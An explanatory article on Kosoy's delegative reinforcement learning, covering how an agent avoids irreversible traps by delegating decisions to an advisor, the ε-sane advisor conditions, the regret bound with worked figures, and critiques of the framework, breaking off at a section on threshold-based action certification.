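# What delegative reinforcement learning assumes about its advisor

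## Why learning without fatal mistakes needs outside help

Delegative reinforcement learning is a theoretical setting for machine learning in which a learning system, the agent, may hand individual decisions to an outside advisor, usually representing a human expert or operator. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed it, mainly between 2017 and 2019, to let an agent learn about an unfamiliar environment without ever making an irreparable mistake. Kosoy proved that if the advisor meets certain conditions, the agent ends up doing almost as well as if it had known the environment from the start. How useful the proof is depends on those conditions, because they cover everything the agent cannot safely find out by itself.

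In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, sees what happens, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. This works well where errors do little harm. Delegative reinforcement learning (delegative RL) is meant for cases where a single error can be fatal.

### The terms of the problem

The standard model of such an agent's world is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a finite set of actions. A table gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action, and a rule assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to each round. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has seen so far. In Kosoy's setting, the agent knows which states, actions and rewards exist but doesn't know the probabilities, so it cannot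 tell in advance where an action leads.

Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The reward of round n has weight γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. The horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of rounds that matter. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 rounds, and as γ approaches 1 the agent plans further and further ahead.

Regret measures how much an agent loses by not knowing its environment. It is the gap between what the best policy would have earned there on average and what the agent's policy π earns:

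Regret(π) = EU* − EU(π), where EU(π) is the expected value of (1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards of successive rounds, and EU* is the highest EU that any policy can reach. The factor (1−γ) scales the sum so that a reward of 1 in every round totals 1. Regret therefore lies between 0 and 1. At a horizon of 100 rounds, a regret of 0.01 is roughly the loss from forfeiting the full reward of one early round, and a regret of 0.5 means that the agent loses half of all attainable value. An agent learns an environment, in the sense used here, if its regret shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. Theorists who add up raw rewards without the scaling factor call the same property sublinear regret.

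A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer recover some fixed share of the long-run value, however well it acts afterwards. A mistake that wastes ten rounds is not a trap, because ten rounds are negligible over a long enough horizon. An action is safe if it loses no long-run value, and optimal if it is best for every sufficiently long horizon. All optimal actions are safe, but many safe actions just waste time.

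### Two environments and one first move

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows the difficulty with a small example that has two environments. In both, the agent starts in state s₁ and has two actions, a and b. In the first environment, action a earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in s₁, so it can collect 1 in every round. Action b moves it to a trap, a second state s₂ where it stays forever and earns 0 whatever it does. The second environment swaps the two actions, so b earns the steady reward and a leads to the trap.

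Suppose the agent knows it is in one of these two environments but not which one. Before its first move it has seen nothing that distinguishes them, so it must choose that move the same way in both. Let p be the probability that its first action is a. In the first environment it falls into the trap with probability at least 1−p, and falling in the first round loses the whole value of 1, so its regret is at least 1−p. By the same reasoning, its regret in the second environment is at least p. These add up to at least 1, so in at least one of the environments the regret is one half or more. An agent that always starts with a has regret 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while one that chooses its first action by tossing a coin has regret one half in each.

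This calculation does not depend on the length of the horizon or the agent's computing power. A cleverer algorithm would still have to choose its first move with the same lack of evidence, and it could get that evidence only by making a move that may be fatal.

The problem is hard only because the agent cannot leave the trap. If the wrong action instead lost the agent one round's reward and left it in s₁, the agent could try b, observe a reward of 0, and take a from then on. Its regret would be 0.01 at a horizon of 100 rounds and 0.0001 at a horizon of 10,000.

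### The two usual escapes

Kosoy points out that most of the performance guarantees proved for reinforcement learning avoid this obstacle in one of two ways. Some theorists assume that the environment contains no traps, which in effect removes s₂ from the example. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, a model named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A bandit has only one state, so no pull of a lever can reduce what later pulls can earn, and algorithms with guaranteed low regret for it are well known.

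Others divide time into episodes. In the simplest version, the world returns to its starting state at the end of each episode. A subtler version does not reset the world, but compares the agent in each episode with a policy that made the same choices in earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the present one. In the example, an agent that falls into s₂ during the first episode earns 0 in the second, but so does the comparison policy, since it is in s₂ as well. The measured regret is therefore zero from the second episode onward, although the agent will never earn anything again.

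An algorithm can therefore score well on the episodic measure and still destroy itself. Kosoy goes further, claiming that algorithms built to do well by this measure over a broad enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration. In the example, an agent might already favour the right action but pick at random in one round out of a hundred, as common versions of Q-learning do. Half of those random picks are fatal, so the agent dies with probability 0.005 per round and has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

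Both escapes are reasonable in some settings. A program learning a board game can lose ten thousand games without harming anyone. The problem arises in tasks that run once and cannot restart, such as Kosoy's examples of controlling a spaceship, surgery and rescue work. A good simulator would make such a task episodic, so her argument applies where no simulation captures enough of the physical world for reliable training.

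### Handing over a decision

If the agent cannot obtain the missing information by experiment, it must have it beforehand or get it from someone. Kosoy regards this as a mild requirement, at least for tasks that people can already perform, since people then have the necessary knowledge. The hard part is transferring it to the agent. Writing it down as a formal specification is difficult because much of what people know is complicated and partly intuitive. She therefore prefers a procedure in which a human stays involved while the agent learns.

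In delegative RL each round runs as follows.

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It chooses either an ordinary action or a special action, written ⊥, which means delegation.
3. If it chose an ordinary action, that action takes effect. If it chose ⊥, the advisor picks an ordinary action, which affects the environment exactly as though the agent had taken it.
4. The agent observes the new state and receives its reward. After a delegation it also sees which action the advisor picked.

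When the agent delegates, the advisor's choice takes effect immediately and the agent can't refuse it, so an advisor's mistake does as much damage as the agent's own. In Kosoy's paper, delegation carries no penalty of its own. The agent loses reward by delegating only to the extent that the advisor chooses worse than an informed agent would.

The agent uses what it sees to choose between hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a possible environment and how the advisor behaves in it, so the agent can draw conclusions about the environment from the advisor's choices.

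### From "ask for help" to a regret bound

The idea of a learner that asks for help is much older than Kosoy's work. She credits the setting to Jeffery Clouse, who called it "ask for help", and cites his 1997 technical report, which shares its title with his 1996 doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. In an earlier system, which Clouse built with Paul Utgoff in 1992, a human teacher watched the learner and decided when to step in. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) observes that such constant monitoring may take too much time or money in practice, and that teachers in this system and several like it rely on their own judgement, with no rule for the best moment to intervene.

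A learner that asks for help also needs a way to recognise that it is in danger. According to García and Fernández, Clouse's learner asked for help when the available actions had similar Q-values, which are the learner's running estimates of the long-run reward each action will bring. This is a sensible test for indecision but a weaker one for danger, because a learner with a confident but wrong estimate has no reason to ask.

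Other researchers used different signals to decide when the learner should rely on its teacher. García and Fernández built a learner that turned to its teacher when the current state was too far from any it had stored in memory, though they concede that by then it may be too late. Alborz Geramifard and colleagues had the learner check each intended action against a model of forbidden states and use the teacher's action whenever the check failed. They assumed that the teacher's action was safe. So researchers had already assumed a reliable helper before Kosoy made the assumption explicit.

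To the best of Kosoy's knowledge, the earlier work had no regret bound, meaning a proof that the agent's loss stays below a stated limit. She worked towards one in steps. Her first version, in 2017, covered very general environments and let only the advisor see the reward, so the agent had to infer from the advisor's choices what was dangerous and what was worth pursuing. This required a lot of the advisor, whose most likely choice had to be the best action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), posted on 5 October, narrowed the problem to finite Markov decision processes and let the agent see the reward. These changes allowed a much weaker assumption about the advisor, who only had to avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take a nearly optimal one.

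She prepared the 2019 paper for a workshop on safe machine learning at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. It presents this second version in compact form and leaves out some of her results. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2019), mentions two omissions: an extension to cases where something tampers with the reward or the advice, and a variant in which the agent averts catastrophes that the advisor could not avert alone. The announcement also acknowledges that the models still make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions".

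### The example with an advisor

Suppose the agent in state s₁ also has an advisor who knows which of the two actions is fatal and never takes it. The agent now assigns probability one half to each of two hypotheses. Either it is in the first environment and the advisor always picks a, or it is in the second and the advisor always picks b.

In the first round the agent delegates, and the advisor picks a. The advisor would never pick a under the second hypothesis, so the agent's belief in the first environment rises from one half to one, and it takes a by itself in every later round. If the advisor had picked b, the agent would have settled on b in the same way. The delegated round earns the full reward of 1, so the regret is zero in both environments, whereas without help it was at least one half in one of them. In this small environment, the agent could also have identified the right action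 from the fact that it was still in s₁. In larger environments, a state the agent cannot recover from may look like any other when the agent enters it, and then only the advisor's choice can warn the agent.

All of this depends on how the advisor acts, because delegating to someone who chooses by coin toss is as deadly as guessing. The first requirement is therefore that the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap.

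Safety alone is not enough. Suppose the agent in the example has a third action, c, which earns nothing in the current round and leaves it in s₁. An advisor who always picks c is safe but useless, because the agent never finds out which of a and b it may take. Now suppose the advisor picks c half the time and the right action otherwise. The agent delegates until it first sees a or b, which takes two rounds on average, and then acts alone. At a horizon of 100 rounds, its regret is just under 0.01. If it delegated forever, it would lose half the value. The agent therefore benefits from the advisor's knowledge without copying the advisor's habit of picking c. The second requirement is that, in every state, the advisor must take some long-run optimal action with at least a certain minimum probability. Kosoy calls an advisor who meets both requirements ε-sane, where ε is that minimum.

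The remaining requirement is that the agent can call the advisor in every state. In the original form of the example, with a and b as the only actions, if the advisor became available one round late, the agent would have to make its first move alone, and the earlier calculation would apply again. This requirement is easy to miss in Kosoy's paper because she builds it into the rules of the setting, where ⊥ is always an available action.

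## The regret theorem and what it asks of the advisor

Kosoy's 2019 paper combines the first two requirements, safety and a minimum probability of optimal actions, in a single definition.

### What an ε-sane advisor does

Let υ(a|s) be the probability that the advisor picks action a in state s. For a given environment and a number ε between 0 and 1, Kosoy calls the advisor ε-sane if both of these conditions hold in every state s:

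- Safety: if υ(a|s) > 0, then a belongs to A⁰(s), the set of safe actions in s.
- Minimum probability: some action a in A*(s), the set of optimal actions in s, has υ(a|s) > ε.

Let Q(s,a,γ) be the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts perfectly afterwards. As γ approaches 1, Q(s,a,γ) approaches a limit, Q⁰(s,a), which ignores any loss confined to a fixed number of rounds. For instance, wasting ten rounds lowers the value by about 0.01 at a horizon of 1,000 rounds, by about 0.00001 at a horizon of a million, and by nothing in the limit. The safe actions are those with the highest Q⁰. The optimal actions are those with the highest Q(s,a,γ) for every γ close enough to 1.

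A safe action can still carry risk, because Q⁰ is an average over chance outcomes and the definition compares an action's Q⁰ only with that of the other actions in the same state. Suppose an illness kills 10 per cent of patients under the best treatment and more under every other. The best treatment is then a safe action, and a sane advisor may choose it and the patient may still die. But a treatment that kills 10.1 per cent of patients is unsafe, and an advisor who picks it once in a million cases is not ε-sane for any ε.

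The theorem still holds, with a smaller ε, if the advisor takes an optimal action in only one case out of ten thousand, but the safety condition allows no exceptions. A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, apparently Kosoy's own, lists these two conditions as the things delegative RL "only" requires, with the quotation marks in the original. The comment also explains the method behind such conditions, which is to start with as many simplifying assumptions as possible without losing the core of the problem, solve that model, and then relax the assumptions. In her 2017 post, Kosoy had already called a version of the definition unrealistic for humans because it assumes an advisor who can avoid any catastrophe.

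That post used a slightly weaker minimum-probability condition. Kosoy expanded the value of an action in powers of 1−γ, where the leading term is the long-run value and the next term captures losses worth a fixed number of rounds. The advisor had to give a probability above ε to some action that lost nothing in either term, even if it was suboptimal in later, smaller terms. The 2017 advisor could also use the whole history, whereas the 2019 advisor's probabilities depend only on the present state.

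### Delegation in every state

The agent in Kosoy's theorem does not act in the original environment M but in an enlarged one, written M[υ], which contains the advisor. Its actions are the ordinary ones plus ⊥, and this one set of actions serves for all states. If the agent plays ⊥ in state s, the probability that the advisor picks c and the world moves to state t is

υ(c|s) · T(t|s,c)

where T(t|s,c) is the probability that action c leads from s to t. Over all c and t these probabilities add up to 1. There is no outcome in which nobody answers, and none in which the answer comes a round later.

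M[υ] requires the advisor to be available, though availability is not listed among the theorem's conditions. An overseer who sleeps, or who needs an hour to think while the world moves on, does not violate ε-sanity, which concerns only what the advisor picks when called. But such an overseer falls outside M[υ], so the theorem does not apply.

### The algorithm

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each with probability 1/N. The hypotheses share the same states, actions and rewards, and the advisor must be ε-sane under every one of them. Before the first round, the agent works out a plan for each hypothesis. The plan specifies, for every state, an optimal action that the advisor takes with probability above ε under that hypothesis. The minimum-probability condition guarantees that such an action exists.

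Kosoy builds on posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief in each, and acts as if it were true. In a world that restarts, the agent can draw a new hypothesis at each restart. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) explains that the standard approach in a world that doesn't restart is to impose artificial episodes and keep one policy throughout each. Kosoy's agent does this with intervals of T rounds, which give a plan time to work.

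1. The agent draws a hypothesis in proportion to its belief.
2. In each round of the interval, it looks up the action that the plan for this hypothesis recommends in the present state.
3. If there is any surviving hypothesis under which the advisor never takes that action in that state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
4. It observes the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
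5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

The agent may discard the hypothesis it drew for the current interval. It then has no plan until the next draw, so it takes any action that the advisor might take under every surviving hypothesis, and delegates if no such action exists.

In step 3 the agent consults its own hypotheses about what the advisor might do, not the advisor. Under *Value learning is only asymptotically safe*, a reader asked whether the agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the human take it there. The reply, evidently from Kosoy, was that the agent generalises. If earlier observations have left only hypotheses under which the advisor might take the action in a given state, the agent can take it there even if it has never visited that state. This is why the regret bound grows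 with the number of hypotheses rather than the number of states.

A small example illustrates the steps. The agent starts in a state where the reward is 0.5 per round. Action c keeps it there, and action a moves it permanently to another state. Under the first hypothesis, the new state gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the advisor picks a with probability 0.01 and otherwise picks c. Under the second, the new state is a trap with reward 0, and the advisor always picks c. Each hypothesis has prior probability one half, and η is 0.001.

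When the agent draws the grim hypothesis, its plan is to take c. The advisor might pick c under either hypothesis, so the agent takes it without delegating. When the agent draws the hopeful hypothesis, its plan is to take a, which the advisor would never pick if the grim hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates. If the advisor picks a, that refutes the grim hypothesis and puts the agent in the better state. Each time the advisor picks c instead, the odds on the hopeful hypothesis shrink by 1 per cent. After 688 delegations without an a, the probability of the hopeful hypothesis falls below 0.001, and the agent discards it and takes c from then on.

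If the hopeful hypothesis is true, the advisor still has a probability of about 0.001 of picking c 688 times in a row. Step 5 then discards the true hypothesis, and the agent is stuck with half the attainable reward. Without step 5, however, the agent would have to guard against every possible danger forever, however unlikely, and could go on delegating because of one it had almost ruled out. Discarding lets it take what Kosoy calls calculated risks. In a less forgiving example, the discarded true hypothesis might have been the only one that marked an action as fatal.

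### What the bound promises

Kosoy's main result comes in two forms, Theorem 1, which leaves η and T open, and Corollary 1, which picks good values for them. According to the corollary, whichever of the N hypotheses is true, the agent's regret is below

C · Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1))^(1/4)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- 1−γ is one divided by the horizon.
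- N is the number of hypotheses, and ln N its natural logarithm.
- ε is the minimum probability from the definition of sanity.
- |A| is the number of ordinary actions.
- t̄ measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost, in rounds of reward, averaged over the hypotheses.
- C is a fixed constant, the same for all environments, whose value Kosoy does not work out.

The definition of t̄ starts from the best value attainable from a state, as a function of the discount factor. Each hypothesis has a steepest slope of this function over all states and all discount factors between γ and 1, and t̄ is the average of these slopes. If t̄ is typical of the hypotheses, a recoverable mistake lowers the value by at most about (1−γ) · t̄ on the scale from 0 to 1. Kosoy relates the slope to how fast the world settles down when the agent acts optimally. If the distance from equilibrium starts at 1 and shrinks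 by a tenth each round, and the world has no cycles, her formula gives an upper bound of 20 rounds on the slope.

The corollary also requires a long enough horizon. The discount factor γ must be close enough to 1 that raising it further doesn't change the optimal actions under any hypothesis, and 1−γ must be at most (t̄+1)³/(N² ln N) times the smaller of ε and 1/|A|.

With ten hypotheses, ten actions, an advisor with ε = 0.01, and t̄ = 1, the product inside Ξ is 10⁶ × 2.30 × 110 × 2, or about 507 million, and its fourth root is about 150. The last requirement on the horizon is easy to meet here, since about 2,900 rounds satisfy it. But with C set to 1, the bound at 1−γ = 10⁻⁸ is 150 × 0.01 = 1.5, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed 1. At 1−γ = 10⁻¹² the bound is 150 × 0.001 = 0.15, which does limit regret. The bound first drops below 1 at a horizon of about 507 million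 rounds. At one decision per second, that many rounds take 16 years, and 10¹² rounds take about 32,000 years.

These figures bound the agent's worst-case loss and do not predict its actual loss. In the example with the hopeful and the grim hypothesis, a few hundred delegations were enough to decide between them. The theorem is best understood as a proof that learning succeeds in the limit, and nobody should use it to set the parameters of a real system.

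The formula is more useful for comparing the assumptions. If the advisor takes optimal actions a hundred times more rarely, so that ε is 0.0001, Ξ rises from 150 to about 460. If the agent starts with 1,000 hypotheses instead of ten, Ξ rises to almost 200,000. The agent can therefore cope with an advisor who rarely acts optimally far more easily than with a large number of hypotheses.

The horizon must grow sixteenfold to halve the bound. In raw rewards, without the scaling factor, the permitted loss grows as the horizon to the power 3/4. In Kosoy's first version, which assumed more of the advisor, the power was 2/3. The two settings also differ in other ways, so comparing the rates does not show exactly how much the weaker assumption loosens the bound.

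A separate part of the corollary limits how often the agent calls for help. The probability that it delegates more than K times, over its whole endless run, is at most

C · (Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4) + (1/K) · (N⁶ · (ln N)³ · (1/ε + |A|)³ / (1−γ))^(1/4))

In the worked case at 1−γ = 10⁻¹², the root that multiplies 1/K is about 2 million. With C = 1 again, the probability of more than K = 20 million delegations is at most 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. That many delegations would exhaust any human advisor, but they take up one in every 50,000 rounds of this horizon. The 0.15 does not shrink as K grows, because it covers the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis, after which nothing limits its delegations.

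### Four sources of regret

Theorem 1 shows where the loss comes from. It limits the average regret over the N hypotheses to

C · (ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ) T ln N / η) + ((1−γ) T ln N / η²) · (1/ε + |A|))

For the worked case at 1−γ = 10⁻¹², Kosoy picks η ≈ 0.0015 and T ≈ 133. The agent draws a new hypothesis every 133 rounds and discards any hypothesis with a probability below 0.15 per cent. The table gives the four parts of the sum for these values, without the constant C.

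| Part of the bound | What causes the loss | Size | Condition on the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ηN | the agent may discard the true hypothesis | 0.015 | none |
| t̄/T | recoverable setbacks carried from one interval to the next | 0.0075 | safety |
| √((1−γ) T ln N / η) | plans made for wrong hypotheses | 0.0005 | none |
| ((1−γ) T ln N / η²) · (1/ε + Size of A) | rounds in which the advisor acts | 0.015 | minimum probability |

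These are averages, and the regret under a single hypothesis may be up to N times the average, which here means ten times. This factor turns the two largest entries into the 0.15 in the corollary, and the constant C absorbs the rest.

A lower η makes the agent less likely to rule out the true hypothesis, but it also makes the agent delegate for longer over hypotheses it considers unlikely. A longer interval T reduces the number of setbacks but keeps the agent on a plan that may be wrong for longer. As the horizon grows, Kosoy lowers η and lengthens T, so an agent that plans further ahead is also more cautious about what it rules out.

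### How safety enters the proof

Suppose first that the agent has not discarded the true hypothesis. By step 3, the agent takes an action only if the advisor has a nonzero probability of taking it under every surviving hypothesis. The true hypothesis is one of these, so the real advisor might take the action too. Under the safety condition, every action the real advisor might take is safe, so the agent's action is safe. The agent does not need to know where the traps are, only that the advisor would not rule the action out.

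When no action passes this test, the agent delegates. The safety condition then applies again, this time to the action the advisor takes, so delegating is harmless whenever the agent is in doubt. This step of the proof depends on availability, because if ⊥ were missing in even one state, the agent might have no certified action there and would still have to act.

Since the agent's own actions and the delegated ones are all safe, Kosoy can show that the agent's long-run prospects stay constant on average. Let V⁰(s) be the long-run value of a state, the limit of the best attainable value from s as γ approaches 1. After a safe action, the expected V⁰ of the next state equals the V⁰ of the present one, which makes V⁰ a martingale. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the patient from the earlier example has a long-run value of 0.9 before treatment. Afterwards it is 1 or 0, but the average is still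 0.9, so choosing the treatment does not lower the expected value even though the patient may die.

Kosoy needs this because she compares the agent, interval by interval, with a policy that shares its past and acts optimally from then on. On its own, this comparison would hide traps. But if every action is safe, the agent and the optimal policy have the same expected V⁰ at the end of the interval. V⁰ differs from the value at the actual discount factor by at most t(1−γ), where t is the slope behind t̄, so the agent carries over a loss of at most 2t(1−γ) from each interval. About 1/((1−γ)T) intervals fall within the horizon, so the total is about 2t/T, the second entry in the table.

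An unsafe action would invalidate this calculation, because it removes a share of V⁰ that does not shrink as γ approaches 1. A single such loss early on can outweigh all the other gains from a longer horizon, so a different theorem is needed for an advisor that sometimes takes unsafe actions.

### How the minimum probability enters the proof

Safe delegation could still go on for ever. The minimum-probability condition prevents this by making each delegation informative.

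When the agent delegates in step 3, it holds at least two conflicting hypotheses, each with a probability of at least η, since it would otherwise have discarded them. Under the hypothesis it has drawn, the advisor takes the proposed action with a probability above ε. Under another, the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor therefore gives the agent evidence about which is right. If the advisor takes the action, the agent can rule out the second hypothesis. If not, the first becomes slightly less likely relative to the second.

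Kosoy measures the gain as the expected drop in the agent's uncertainty. She proves that each delegation yields at least

η · ln(1 + ε(1−ε)^(1/ε − 1))

which is about 0.37 · ηε when ε is small. At the start, with N equally likely hypotheses, the uncertainty is ln N. It cannot fall below zero, so the expected number of delegations is at most ln N divided by the gain from each. In the worked case the agent begins with an uncertainty of 2.30, and each delegation removes at least 5.5 millionths on average. That allows about 416,000 delegations, as long as the true hypothesis survives.

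If the agent has discarded the hypothesis it drew, it delegates only when no single action is possible for the advisor under every surviving hypothesis. Whatever the advisor then does is impossible under at least one of these hypotheses, which the agent can discard.

The argument would fail if ε were zero. In the earlier example, if the advisor never picked a even under the hopeful hypothesis, both hypotheses would predict that it picks c every time, and the agent could not distinguish them however often it delegated. The agent would never try a, and under the hopeful hypothesis it would forgo half the value at every horizon.

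To convert the number of delegations into regret, Kosoy counts a whole interval as lost for each one, which assumes the worst about what the advisor does in that time. A further factor of 1/η appears because her comparison assumes that the agent has drawn the true hypothesis, and near the threshold this may happen in only a fraction η of its draws. The regret from delegation therefore has η² in its denominator and is one of the two largest terms in the table.

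The other two entries do not depend on how well the advisor behaves. An agent that follows a plan made for the wrong world earns less than it could, but unless the plan happens to be just as good in the real world, its rewards are evidence of the mistake. Here too, the agent can expect to learn more from a larger loss. Kosoy compares this style of argument to Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy's analysis of ordinary Thompson sampling, which involves no advisor.

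Because the agent might discard the true hypothesis, she first imagines an agent that receives a signal identifying the true hypothesis whenever it is about to discard it. All the steps above hold for this imaginary agent. The real agent behaves identically unless it discards the true hypothesis. The chance of that, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most η(N−1), or about 1.4 per cent in the worked case. So even with a perfectly sane advisor, the agent is not completely protected from fatal mistakes. The probability of such a mistake shrinks as the horizon grows, but at any given horizon it need not be zero.

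### Why the agent cannot simply delegate every time

An agent can't solve the problem just by delegating in every round, even though delegation is always safe and carries no penalty in itself. Kosoy shows this with the multi-armed bandit, in which all actions are safe. An advisor who picks levers at random automatically satisfies the safety condition, and also satisfies the minimum-probability condition if ε is below 1/|A|, but an agent that always delegated to this advisor would only play at random.

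With ten levers, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the others 0, this advisor earns 0.1 per round on average. An agent that always delegates therefore has a regret of 0.9, however long the horizon is. Kosoy's agent never delegates if it knows that the advisor might pull any lever, because every lever then passes the test in step 3. It finds the good lever by trying them itself.

An ε-sane advisor may fall far short of the best policy, so the regret bound would be a substantial result even without a limit on delegation. The agent learns from the advisor which actions are permissible, and relies on its hypotheses and the rewards it observes for the rest.

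### Whether the theorem covers environments with traps

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the 2017 version achieves its purpose. In a comment under Kosoy's post, he says he searched that version for the word "ergodic" and found nothing. Here, an environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Cohen then found a sentence in which Kosoy assumes, without loss of generality, that all states are reachable from the starting state, since the others can be discarded. "You could just be left with one state after that!" he objects, and he concludes that the result seems to apply only to ergodic environments.

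His objection confuses reachability with ergodicity. If he were right, the theorem would be nearly worthless, because an ergodic environment has no traps and the agent would need no advisor to avoid them. But a state is reachable if some path leads to it from the start, whereas ergodicity also requires a path back. A trap that the agent could stumble into is reachable, so it remains when unreachable states are removed. The removed states have no effect on what the agent earns, because no sequence of actions could lead to them. If only one state remains, the agent could never have left its starting state.

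The two-state example from the 2019 paper confirms this. Action b leads from s₁ to s₂, so s₂ is reachable and stays in the model. No action leads back, so the environment is not ergodic. An advisor who always picks the harmless action is ε-sane for ε = 0.99, for example, and the corollary applies with N = 2 and |A| = 2. The best attainable value is 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂ at every discount factor, so t̄ = 0. Ξ is then about 3.4, and with C = 1 the regret at a horizon of 10⁸ rounds is at most 0.034.

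The sentence Cohen quotes comes from the proof of an auxiliary proposition that Kosoy uses for an extension to corrupt states, in which the advisor and the reward signal stop being reliable. Her proof of the main theorem, the 2017 regret bound, does not use it, and the 2019 theorem has no reachability condition either.

Cohen's second, shorter comment is better supported. Kosoy wrote in 2017 that standard regret bounds in reinforcement learning apply only in the episodic setting, and Cohen replied with two question marks. Regret bounds also exist for a single uninterrupted run if the environment has no traps, as Kosoy acknowledges in the 2019 paper.

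The number of states must be finite, which is a real restriction close to the one Cohen suspected. In a corridor where only the cell at one end gives a reward, a step away from that end is safe because the agent can walk back, and an advisor who chooses each step's direction by coin toss is sane. If the corridor has ten cells, the agent is never more than nine steps from the reward, and t̄ accounts for that distance. An endless corridor has no such limit, so a long series of harmless steps can take the agent so far away that walking back uses up most of the horizon.

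The reply under *Value learning is only asymptotically safe* acknowledges that worlds beyond the finite model cause problems and proposes a further assumption about the advisor. Apart from catastrophes, the advisor's path must stay within some fixed distance of the optimal one, measured by the time it would take to return. Another commenter objected that returning is usually impossible in the real world. The answer was that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately and give an approximate guarantee. That is a conjecture about the world, and the same thread describes finding the precise assumptions needed for infinite state spaces as an open problem.

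## When the advisor sometimes enters a trap

An advisor who acts unsafely just once in a billion decisions still violates the safety condition, so Kosoy's theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that relies on one. Such an agent can do as badly as an agent with no advisor at all. Here, a slip is an unsafe action by an advisor who is usually safe, and δ is the probability of a slip per delegated decision.

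The problem is in step 3 of the algorithm, where the agent acts alone if, under every surviving hypothesis, the advisor has some chance of taking the proposed action. Actions that pass this test are safe as long as the advisor never errs. Once the advisor can slip, it might take any action, including a fatal one, so every action passes.

### One slip in a billion decisions

In the earlier example with two environments, one of the actions a and b earns the steady reward and the other leads to the trap. Suppose that, with probability δ = 10⁻⁹, the advisor picks the action that leads to the trap. Under the first hypothesis, it then picks a with probability 0.999999999 and b with probability 10⁻⁹. Under the second, these probabilities are swapped.

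The agent draws one of the two hypotheses with equal probability. If it draws the first, it plans to take a. Under the second hypothesis the advisor still has a one-in-a-billion chance of picking a, so a passes the test and the agent takes it without delegating. If it draws the second hypothesis, it takes b for the same reason. The agent therefore never delegates, and it enters the trap with probability one half. Its regret is one half in both environments, the same as that of an agent that has no advisor and tosses a coin. When δ = 0, the same agent delegates once and has a regret of zero.

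The advisor would have made the fatal choice once in a billion cases, while the agent makes it half the time. Delegating once would have given the agent enough information to move its odds from even to a billion to one.

The agent would do better here if its hypotheses were wrong about the advisor. If both hypotheses included an advisor that never slips, the agent would delegate its first move and enter the trap only if the advisor slipped on that move. But wrongly assuming that the advisor is perfect is also dangerous. Suppose an action leads to a trap one time in a hundred, and the advisor takes it once by mistake, most likely without harm. The agent then rules out every hypothesis under which the action is unsafe, including the one that describes the environment correctly, because under those hypotheses the advisor never takes the action. If the action is optimal under a remaining hypothesis,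 the agent may take it repeatedly, and its chance of surviving 500 repetitions is less than 1 per cent.

### Cohen's question and Kosoy's answer

Michael Cohen raised the problem in 2021 in the comments on his post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which presents an algorithm that learns to imitate a human demonstrator and asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. Kosoy commented that her delegative RL paper uses the same method. Cohen then asked whether there is no limit on the probability that her agent falls into a trap if the demonstrator falls into it with probability 10⁻⁹. Kosoy answered yes, because the paper assumes that the advisor takes unsafe actions with probability exactly zero.

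"No limit" is true even when the advisor rarely errs. Suppose there are 100 actions and 100 environments. In each environment a different action is harmless and the other 99 are fatal. If the advisor takes a fatal action once in a billion decisions, and its slips are spread over all the fatal actions, then every action passes, as before. The agent has to guess, so it dies with probability 0.99.

Kosoy added that the result is "straightforward" to generalise to an advisor who takes unsafe actions with a probability δ far smaller than ε, the minimum probability of an optimal action. She also pointed to her earlier theorem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017), where the advisor is a soft-maximiser and no action has to have zero probability. But for the delegative RL paper, she said she had worked out the details only for an advisor who never takes unsafe actions.

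Cohen was not satisfied with a condition on δ and ε, because the programmers may know neither number. He wanted a bound on how much more likely the agent is than the advisor to do something unsafe, which Kosoy had not derived. She replied that getting the best regret bound requires knowing δ and ε, but that one can otherwise replace them with guesses that shrink as the horizon grows. The guess for ε must fall towards zero more slowly than 1−γ. Regret then still vanishes in the limit, though its size at a given horizon is unknown.

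Guessing ε weakens the regret bound considerably even if the advisor never slips. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and t̄ = 1, as in the worked case, suppose the programmers know nothing about ε and set it to √(1−γ). At a horizon of 10¹² rounds, this guess is one in a million and the regret bound with C = 1 is about 1.5. The bound is uninformative until it drops below 1, which first happens at about 2 × 10¹³ rounds, compared with 507 million when the programmers know that ε is 0.01. Slips make matters worse, because a guess for δ that shrinks as the horizon grows will eventually fall below the true δ unless the advisor also becomes more careful.

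### Certifying actions by a threshold

The obvious repair is to replace the requirement of a nonzero probability with a threshold θ between δ and ε. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor takes that action with probability above θ under every surviving hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates.

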